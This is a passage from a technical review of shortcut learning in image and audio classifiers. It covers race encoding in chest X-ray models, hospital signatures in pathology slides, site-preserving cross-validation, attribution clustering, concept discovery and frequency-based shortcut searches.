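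### Whether diagnostic models rely on race

Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, as did Burns and colleagues, so the AUCs measure how well race can be predicted from the input, not whether diagnostic networks rely on it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that diagnostic models rely on the demographic information they encode. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. Among models for detecting pleural effusion, those that encoded race more strongly also had a larger gap between Black and White patients in the share of cases they missed (a correlation of 0.71). Yang and colleagues conclude that diagnostic models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation is consistent with this conclusion, but it could also arise if some training settings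 strengthened the encoding and widened the gap for separate reasons.

Training methods that discourage such shortcuts narrowed the gaps on data from the original hospital, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed race from the internal features directly. They took general-purpose image models, left their weights unchanged, and fitted a linear regression that predicted each X-ray's features $X$ from an attribute $a$ of the patient. Subtracting the prediction gives

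$$\tilde{X} = X - \hat{X}(a),$$

which no longer contains anything that varies linearly with the attribute. They then trained one diagnostic classifier on $X$ and another on $\tilde{X}$ and compared their AUCs. Race was decodable from the original features with an average AUC of 0.83, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. A history of heart failure was less decodable (0.774), but removing it cost 0.018, the most of any of the 24 attributes.

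This suggests that simple classifiers built on these features have little need for race. It does not prove that the original classifiers ignored race, because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after the removal. The removal was also incomplete, since a small nonlinear network could still decode race from $\tilde{X}$ with an AUC of 0.91. The diagnostic classifiers were linear and could not use that remaining information directly, but a more flexible classifier might.

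A difference in performance between racial groups is not evidence of reliance on race either. Lotfinia and colleagues compared 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. (When they pooled patients from different hospitals, 40 of the models showed a significant difference, so differences between hospitals can look like differences between races here too.) But with the same decision threshold for all patients, 107 of the models had significantly different false positive rates between racial groups at one hospital. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease.

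Similar differences appeared when the image features came from a network with random weights, so the gap can appear even if that network has learned nothing about race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model. They also note that their AUC tests could have missed moderate differences, because a typical test at that hospital needed a gap of about 0.08 to detect one.

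*DDxBasis* (2026) supports Lotter's emphasis on the view. It tests a chest X-ray classifier on two sets of cases. In the first set, the diseased patients were X-rayed in the view in which the disease is common and the healthy patients in the view in which it is rare, so relying on the view favours the correct answer. In the second set, this is reversed. The classifier's AUC was 0.225 higher on the first set. The two sets contain different patients, so some of the gap could reflect how ill they were.

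The same test gave a gap of 0.046 for film rotation, which leaves black corners in the picture. The researchers filled in the corners, reducing them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the gap did not shrink (it was 0.051 afterwards), so the classifier was responding to something else in those X-rays.

### The hospital in a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The Cancer Genome Atlas holds more than 20,000 digital images of such slides from many hospitals, and researchers have trained networks on them to predict survival, mutations and other characteristics. The hospitals differ in how they preserve the tissue, how long they stain it, how they scan it and which patients they treat.

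In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted each slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of the networks' performance.

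Colour was an obvious possible cue, and pathology researchers have standard methods for making it more uniform. Howard and colleagues tried several. The AUC fell modestly but remained above 0.85 for every method and every type of cancer, even when the images were converted to greyscale.

This may be partly because these methods correct colour and leave texture largely alone. Howard and colleagues measured colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, which do not depend on where the pixels are, and texture statistics, which depend on which brightnesses occur side by side. For example, the rows 1, 1, 9, 9 and 1, 9, 1, 9 have the same histogram, but a 1 is next to a 9 once in the first row and three times in the second. In breast cancer slides, normalisation made some colour statistics more alike across hospitals, but every texture statistic still varied more between hospitals than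 any colour statistic did.

The methods did not fully remove colour differences either. Howard and colleagues took slides from 69 patients at one hospital and added an artificial staining artefact to 23 of them. Networks identified the altered slides perfectly (AUC 1.00), and the most effective normalisation, a greyscale method, lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

### Leaving whole hospitals out

Howard and colleagues used site-preserving cross-validation to test whether differences between the hospitals mattered. The method requires knowing where each slide came from, but not exactly what distinguished the hospitals.

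Ordinary cross-validation divides patients into groups called folds, three in this case, and tests a network on each fold after training it on the other two. Most hospitals have patients in every fold, so a rule that links a hospital to a label works in testing as well as in training. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of slides, and a mutation is present in 70% of tumours at one and 30% at the other. A network that recognised only the hospital would still predict the mutation with an AUC of 0.70.

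Site-preserving cross-validation puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, so the network is always tested on hospitals it was not trained on. In the example, learning how slides from the first two hospitals look would not help it predict the mutation at a third.

The difficulty is that whole hospitals rarely divide into balanced folds. One fold might end up with nearly all the patients who have the mutation. Howard and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Let $n_{sc}$ be the number of patients from hospital $s$ in class $c$ (for example, with the mutation), let $N_c$ be the total in that class, and let $z_{sj}$ be 1 if hospital $s$ goes into fold $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $k$ folds, one way to express the aim is to minimise

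$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{s} n_{sc}\,z_{sj} - \frac{N_c}{k}\right)^2,$$

with each hospital in exactly one fold. The sum is zero when every class is evenly spread. Howard and colleagues matched the balance of ordinary folds exactly for 32 of the 58 features they studied. Seven features had sizeable imbalances, all of them in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed patients.

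They then trained networks to predict each feature under both schemes. The average AUC was 0.069 lower with site-preserving folds. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the ordinary scheme, 51 had a lower AUC, and 20 were no longer significantly detectable. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Ordinary folds | Site-preserving folds |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
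| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| *ALK* fusion (a genetic rearrangement), lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Features with a clear basis in the tissue's appearance, such as tumour grade, mostly changed little, as expected if the test separates what networks learn about tumours from what they learn about hospitals. Colour normalisation helped somewhat, reducing the share of predictable features that became undetectable under site-preserving folds from 35.7% to between 17.5% and 26.8%.

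The errors on slides from the University of Chicago are more direct evidence of a shortcut. Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary folds, whose training data included other Chicago slides, wrongly predicted African ancestry there significantly more often than networks trained with site-preserving folds. However, the comparison covers only 20 patients, of whom just three had European ancestry.

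AUC can fall under this test even if the network did not use a shortcut. Hospitals treat different patients, and a real biological association might exist at only one of them. Some of the mutations were also rare, so their AUCs could have changed by chance. The test also does not identify the cue, which could come from the staining, the scanner, image compression or the patients themselves.

Testing on held-out hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 when trained on chest X-rays from one dataset and tested on another. Whatever those networks detect is present at all the hospitals, so a diagnostic model that relied on it might still pass the test.

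## Finding cues that nobody has named, using explanations and concept discovery

When tests of the named cues fail to explain a model's success, an auditor can look for other candidate cues by studying which parts of the inputs influence the model's output, which patterns its internal units respond to, and which inputs it gets wrong. The auditor still has to test whether the model relies on each candidate.

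### Clustering attribution maps

One common way to compute an attribution map is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's score for a class and passes that score back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the share (the relevance) that unit $j$ received, then

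$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

Suppose the score for "horse" is 6 and two hidden units contributed 4 and 2 to it. Those contributions are their relevances. If two pixels contributed to the first unit in the ratio 3 to 1, they receive relevances of 3 and 1 from it. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to 6.

Each map explains only one picture, so the map for a picture without a source tag may look sensible even if the model relies on such tags. If 1% of the pictures in a class contain the cue, someone who inspects 100 random maps from that class has about a 37% chance of never seeing it.

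Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their 2019 article on the horse tag, sorts the maps automatically so that a person can look at a few from each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute a map for every picture of interest. Shrinking the maps can make the later steps faster and more robust.
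2. Measure the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example as $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Set it to zero for maps that are not near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the others.
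4. Find the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one assigns a number to every map, so a handful of them give each map a short list of coordinates.
5. Cluster the maps by these coordinates, or plot them, and look at pictures from each cluster.

The eigenvectors separate groups of similar maps because multiplying by $D^{-1}S$ replaces each map's number with a weighted average of the numbers of similar maps. Suppose the maps form two groups with zero similarity between them, and every map in one group is assigned a 1 and every map in the other a 0. Averaging over similar maps leaves these numbers unchanged, so $L$ turns them all into zeros. The numbers therefore form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the smallest possible, that separates the two groups exactly.

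Delzer and Bender demonstrate this on handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all other digits white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clusters, one that the network recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape.

They then tried harder cases. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures, and the smallest combination of class and cue had only ten. They used SpRAy to label each picture with its value of the cue and checked the labels against the truth:

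| Task | Cue | Accuracy of the labels, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 81.8% to 100% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63.4% to 96.5% |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | Colour cast of the hospital | 64.5% to 99.8% in one version, incomplete in the other |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% to 99.4% in one version, no usable labels in the other |
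| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels in either version |

The 20% came from the group for pictures of unsmiling people with a bold watermark. There were ten such pictures. SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group, and six of them belonged there.

Even these results probably overstate how well the method finds unknown cues. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for and tried many settings until the clusters matched it. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they usually drew the cluster boundaries by hand on a plot. The best network layer to analyse also varied with the cue, and maps that looked clear to a person did not reliably give good clusters. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not know the cue could have reproduced their results.

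Some of SpRAy's failures revealed other possible cues. In one set of tissue slides, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image, and all the pictures with the bar showed healthy tissue. It often grouped pictures of blond people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat these groupings as distractions because they wanted labels for a particular cue. An auditor without a particular cue in mind would have found them useful, although nobody tested how much the networks relied on either the bar or the background colour.

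Clustering can also show where a suspected cue appears. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare the audited model's map with maps from a model that predicts an attribute such as gender and a model that learned the original task from balanced data. They look for regions where the audited model agrees with the attribute model in ways that the balanced-data model does not explain, then cluster the results. This can reveal several patterns that an average over the dataset would merge, but someone has to choose the attribute first.

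### Cues that have no location

A saliency map shows which pixels influence the model's output, but not which property of those pixels matters. If it highlights a skin lesion, the model might be using the lesion's shape, its colour or the camera noise in that area. When the cue covers the whole image, knowing where the influential pixels are doesn't help identify it.

The faint wave from the earlier example makes this concrete. There, the linear model multiplies each pixel in column $n$ by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta = 2\pi \cdot 8n/64$. Let the picture be a uniform grey of brightness 128 plus a wave one level high. For a linear model, LRP gives each pixel its value times its weight:

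$$(128 + \cos\theta)\cos\theta = 128\cos\theta + \cos^2\theta.$$

The first term varies between −128 and 128, adds up to zero over the picture, and would be there without the wave. The second term is the cue's contribution. It adds up to the 2,048 calculated earlier but is never more than 1 at any pixel, so the maps with and without the cue would look the same to a person, although both are correct.

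Shrinking the map doesn't help. The wave repeats every eight pixels, so averaging over eight-by-eight blocks removes the first term and leaves 0.5 in every block. This uniform map correctly shows that every part of the picture matters equally. Attribution computed over frequencies would put the total attribution of 2,048 at one frequency.

A map may still help an auditor if the legitimate evidence has a known location. In X-ray diffraction, for example, the positions of peaks in the scattered X-rays carry information about a material's crystal structure. *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (Radar Digital, October 2026) describes two neural networks that researchers at Case Western Reserve University trained on 250 experimental diffraction patterns. Only one network used the relevant physical signals, while the other reached high accuracy by using noise. In such a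 case, high relevance away from the peaks would be a warning, even if the map could not show what the network had found there.

### What explanations reveal to someone without a suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background, each added to one class only. To check that a network had learned to rely on a cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

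They then compared attribution maps from the two kinds of network. Their measure of similarity, SSIM, is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. This table shows how closely the maps for pictures with a tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Attribution method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
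| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both in networks that relied on it and in networks that did not. For plain gradients on dog images, the maps matched the tag more closely in the normal network. An auditor who saw a bright tag in such a map could easily conclude that a model relied on the tag when it did not. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

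Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' maps for pictures without the cue, to represent an auditor who doesn't know to choose pictures that contain it. They conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor, but their numbers are less clear. On the hand X-rays with the tag as the cue, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the two networks (0.35 to 0.39). However, an auditor seldom has a normal network to compare with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

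Two other types of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. When the researchers tested for the cues by name, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Its scores for other concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. They found pictures with the cue only if the auditor started from a picture that had it.

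The same work includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. These were the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious cue:

| Explanation | Not warned about possible cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
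| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. People who had influence functions rated it 3, but they also rated the normal classifier 3, so their ratings didn't distinguish the two.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. Most of the later methods below rank the candidates automatically or describe them in words, so that less depends on what a person notices in a map.

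### Concepts inside the network

A network's internal activations can separate cues that overlap in the picture. The simplest approach is to examine one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several things. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained on the skin-lesion pictures in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. For each neuron in a late layer, they measured what share of the region it responded to lay on the patch. In a convolutional network, some neurons responded mainly to patches, some mainly to lesions, and some switched between the two from picture to picture. Disconnecting the neurons that responded mainly to patches raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Neurons that encoded only the patch were harder to find in vision transformers.

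Concept discovery looks for directions in the activations instead, where a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It rewrites each activation vector $x_i$ as a longer list of numbers $h_i$, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original as $\hat{x}_i$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j |h_{ij}|,$$

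where $M$ is the number of pictures. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises using many units at once, which encourages each unit to represent one recognisable thing, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) applied this to the same kind of skin pictures. They muted the 1% of units that correlated most strongly with the patch and left the classifier unchanged. With 25 labelled pictures per group to identify those units, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. AlexNet, an older network, improved less, from 38.6% to 52.8%. The autoencoder evidently separated the patch from the lesion fairly well in the ResNet. But the researchers used labels to choose which units to mute, and an auditor who does not yet suspect a particular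 cue has no such labels.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank concepts without labels for the cue, by using the model's mistakes. A waterbird that the model misses still has the body of a waterbird. What it probably lacks is the water. A landbird that the model takes for a waterbird probably has water behind it. A spurious concept should therefore be missing from the first kind of mistake and present in the second. The method works as follows:

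1. Collect held-out pictures that the model assigns to a class and cut them into patches.
2. Split the activations for these patches into a small number of concepts. The technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, writes each activation vector as a sum of concept vectors with weights that are zero or positive.
3. For each mistake, compute how the loss $L$ changes with the activations $a$, and move the activations a step towards the right answer, $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$, where $d$ is the size of the step. The model's own weights don't change.
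4. Record which concepts the step switches on or off.

A concept's score is the average of two rates: how often the step switches the concept on for members of the class that the model missed, and how often it switches the concept off for pictures the model wrongly assigned to the class. Changes in the opposite direction lower the score. Suppose the model misses 20 waterbirds, and the concept "sea" is active in 2 of them before the step and 16 after it. The first rate is 14/20, or 0.7. If the model also mistakes 10 landbirds for waterbirds, and the concept is active in 9 of them before the step and 2 after it, the second rate is 7/10, or 0.7. The score is therefore 0.7.

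On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 came reliably from the background. A separate image classifier labelled their most typical patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, which is good evidence that the model relied on the background concepts. However, the 0.55 threshold came from data where Vitry and colleagues already knew the cue, so a new dataset might need a different one.

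The results were less clear for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known cue was gender. The top concepts captured the shape and length of hair and correlated only weakly with gender. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but its results varied so much between runs that the comparison is largely inconclusive. Vitry and colleagues think a patch-based method can't capture gender as one direction because gender is spread over too much of the face.

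A faint stripe across the whole picture could cause the same difficulty. Each patch contains only part of the stripe, and enlarging the patch to the network's input size also widens the stripe, so the network may no longer respond to it. The method also needs enough mistakes to average over, and it can give a high score to a legitimate feature that is hidden in many pictures, such as a beak turned away from the camera.

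Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for spurious concepts in the connections between concepts rather than in mistakes. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation inside a vision transformer. Each of its concepts reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. The strength of the connection from concept $s$ to concept $t$ is

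$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes to layer $l$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the pattern that activates $t$, the sum runs over the layers between them, and the brackets measure how well the two match.

One way to audit a class is to find the concept that most influences its score, then look for other concepts that connect strongly to that concept but seldom appear with it in pictures of the class. The pictures came from three datasets. This method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two shortcuts that earlier researchers had found by other means. These two examples are encouraging, but they don't show how many shortcuts the method misses or how many harmless concepts it flags.

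The rule probably makes both kinds of error. It treats a concept as legitimate if it has a strong connection to the class and often appears with it, so water behind waterbirds would probably pass, as would a stripe from a camera that took every picture of the class. Chen and colleagues also warn that interference can create strong connections between largely unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. Their rule flags much the same pattern, so an auditor should ablate a flagged concept before trusting the flag.

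They also used the transcoder to remove a known cue from a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image model. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71% with the transcoder, and to 53% and 56% with two sparse autoencoders. They sorted the training pictures by background to do this, so the experiment shows how well the method separates a cue already named.

### Grouping the mistakes

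An auditor can also look for what a model's mistakes have in common. Methods for this, known as subgroup or slice discovery, typically represent each example by an embedding and look for clusters with an unusually high error rate. One such method, DOMINO, which Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes mention in their work on audio, uses embeddings shared between images and text, so it can also describe each cluster in words. If most of the misclassified waterbirds fell into a cluster described as "birds in a forest", the background would be a candidate cue.

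Achara and colleagues point out that such a cluster shows which examples are at risk but not which feature is responsible. If the embedding comes from a model that does not respond to a faint stripe, the mistakes that the stripe causes will be scattered among the others instead of forming a cluster.

The biggest difficulty is that a good shortcut produces few mistakes. In Delzer and Bender's experiment with the small squares, one network was right on 97.5% of the 200 validation pictures, which left only five mistakes, too few to cluster. On a test set with equal numbers from every group, its accuracy was only 51.1%, and in the worst group only 1.8%. If an auditor's data contain hardly any exceptions to the shortcut, it helps to collect some from another source, such as a different hospital or camera, before searching for clusters. The auditor can do this without knowing what the cue is.

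### Describing the evidence in words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, combine attribution with automatic descriptions. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Divide a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, mask different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes. A second model, fitted to these results, estimates the importance of each segment.
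2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts that recur in that class and not in others.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models led to it.

To test this, they chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each pair they trained one classifier on recordings in which the target sound came with its companion and another on recordings without the companion. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse when the companion was absent. Recall here is the average of the classifier's accuracy on the target sound and on everything else:

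| Target | Companion | Recall with companion | Recall without it | Concept that matched the companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly identified three of them. For the fourth, wind, it gave only "Continuous Sound", which might still lead an auditor to the right recordings. The dog classifier had not learned its clock shortcut, and the method did not report a clock for it. The method also reported none of the companion sounds for the classifiers trained without them.

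Bolaños and colleagues describe this as no false alarms, which is true of the cues they had chosen, but an auditor who didn't know those cues would have had more concepts to check. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts included "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise". The explosion was a mislabelled burst of clapping, and the beep was probably music that the method had cut short. The crowd noise was real, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related tags, and the classifier may have been using it.

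Requiring three models to agree removes some made-up answers, but it can also remove a correct one. Audio Flamingo Next, one of the six models, identified the wind, but the vote discarded its answer because the others had not. Such minority answers are worth keeping on a separate list to test later.

All five companions were sounds people can hear and name. A faint electrical hum throughout every recording of one class would be much harder to find. Every segment would contain it, so none would stand out as important, and the language models' output might not include a sound they could barely detect.

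## Searching the frequency spectrum for shortcuts

A hum that runs through a whole recording, or a stripe that runs across a whole picture, is hard to find piece by piece, but it occupies one place in the spectrum. An auditor can start looking there without a model, by comparing the average spectrum of each class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, give each class $c$ a score at every spatial frequency $(u,v)$:

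$$\text{ADCS}^{c}(u,v) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \text{sign}\big(E_c(u,v) - E_{c'}(u,v)\big),$$

where $E_c(u,v)$ is the average strength of that frequency in the class's pictures. With ten classes, the score runs from −9, if every other class is stronger at that frequency, to 9, if every other class is weaker. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds were weak at almost every frequency. Networks learned to recognise these two classes sooner than the others.

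If one camera adds a stripe to one class's images, that class scores 9 at the stripe's frequency only if its average strength there exceeds every other class's. A faint stripe could therefore go unnoticed in a class that is naturally weak at that frequency. The score also ignores the size of a difference, so chance differences can produce high values. An auditor should check that a peak recurs in a second sample.

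Wang and colleagues also generated four artificial datasets, each with one class that contained frequencies from a single band. The networks learned that class first in all four, even when its band was the highest, so a search for shortcuts has to cover the whole spectrum.

### Removing one frequency at a time

Wang and colleagues define a frequency shortcut as a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. To find which frequencies a trained network relies on, they remove each frequency in turn from the pictures of a class and rank the frequencies by how much the network's loss rises. They then filter every test picture to keep only the top 5% of frequencies. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own pictures that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other pictures that it assigns to the class.

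| Network | Class | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 0.80 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 0.54 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18, trained on pictures with altered textures | Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.547 |

Wang and colleagues diagnose a shortcut when both rates are high, because the frequencies then bias the network towards this class whatever the picture shows. A high false positive rate could also arise because filtering out 95% of the spectrum leaves a strange picture, and the network may tend to label any such picture "Siamese cat". The network in the last row gave that label to more than half of the pictures of other things. The ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the cats with few false alarms, which is clearer evidence that the retained frequencies carry information about Siamese cats.

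The ranking can also miss frequencies the network uses, because it measures how much the network depends on each one when all the others are present. If either of two frequencies is enough for the network, as under the OR rule, both end up at the bottom of the ranking. Textures usually spread over many neighbouring frequencies, so this kind of redundancy is probably common. The method works better for a single sharp stripe from a camera, because removing its frequency removes the whole cue.

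### Hierarchical frequency shortcut search

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reverse the test. Their method, hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS), keeps groups of frequencies and asks whether each group is enough. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrum into 16 patches, each 56 by 56 frequencies. (The method also uses shifted, overlapping patches so that the borders matter less.)
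2. Choose 60% of the patches at random and make a mask that keeps only the frequencies in them. Make 500 such masks.
3. Apply each mask to a sample of training pictures, run the network on the results, and compute the average loss for each class separately. A low loss means that the remaining frequencies are enough for that class.
4. For each class, keep the several masks with the lowest loss.
5. Divide the surviving masks into smaller patches, sample 60% of those, and repeat steps 3 and 4. The patches shrink from 56 frequencies on a side to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2, and the number of new masks rises to 2,000 in the last stage.
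6. Take the best mask for each class.

Each stage keeps 60% of what the previous one kept, so after six stages the mask contains about 5% of the spectrum ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$).

One run of the network on a set of filtered pictures gives the losses for all 1,000 classes, which saves time. The search took 220 hours (about 9 days) for a ResNet-18 on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate, extrapolating from their ten-class experiment, that removing one frequency at a time would have taken 354 days.

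On the ten-class data, HFSS found a better mask for eight classes, tied on one and did worse on one. These are the true positive rates for some of them:

| Class | HFSS | Single-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Ox | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Frog | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Container ship | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Zebra | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 |

The older method can miss a lot, as the ox results show. HFSS does not always find the best set either, and the zebra is an example. Its first stage tries 500 masks, though there are about 8,000 ways to choose 10 patches out of 16, and a frequency missing from every surviving mask cannot return later.

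Repeated searches can also give different answers. In five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the masks for "airplane" left stripes in different orientations. Wang and colleagues conclude that different sets of frequencies can produce similar patterns, so a shortcut has no single fixed set. An auditor should therefore run the search several times and look at the filtered pictures as well as the masks. A final mask still contains more than 2,000 frequencies, many of which may be irrelevant. If the real cue were a stripe produced by a camera, HFSS would probably keep it, but the auditor would have to remove the other frequencies to find it.

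### Counting shortcut classes

In HFSS, a class is subject to a shortcut if the true positive rate on filtered test pictures exceeds a threshold. The number of such classes among ImageNet's 1,000 depends heavily on the threshold:

| Network | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
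| CCT, a transformer with convolutional layers | 781 | 142 | 3 |

A rate of 0.1 is weak in practice, but it is about 100 times the rate from guessing. The number of classes above a given rate also depends on how much of the spectrum remains. After the third stage, which keeps 22% of the spectrum, ResNet-18 has a rate above 0.5 on 642 classes, but Wang and colleagues note that images filtered this lightly look much like the originals.

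Unlike the 2023 method, this criterion ignores false positives. The search also chooses masks by their loss on the class's own pictures, so a mask that made the network classify every picture as "ox" would get a perfect score for oxen. The only ResNet-18 class above 0.9 is "window screen", which the network recognised in 94% of the filtered pictures but only 66% of the unfiltered ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies mainly on the retained frequencies, but a picture made from a few scattered waves can look like a mesh whatever it originally showed. Filtering pictures of other classes with the same mask would help show which explanation is right, as would trying random masks of the same size.

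### Test sets where the shortcuts help and where they hurt

Wang and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy on shortcut classes and other classes in several new test sets. The networks did better on the shortcut classes in photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, in photographs corrupted by noise, blur or simulated weather, and under adversarial noise (small changes designed to cause mistakes). They did worse on the shortcut classes in paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, and about equally well on both groups in black-and-white sketches.

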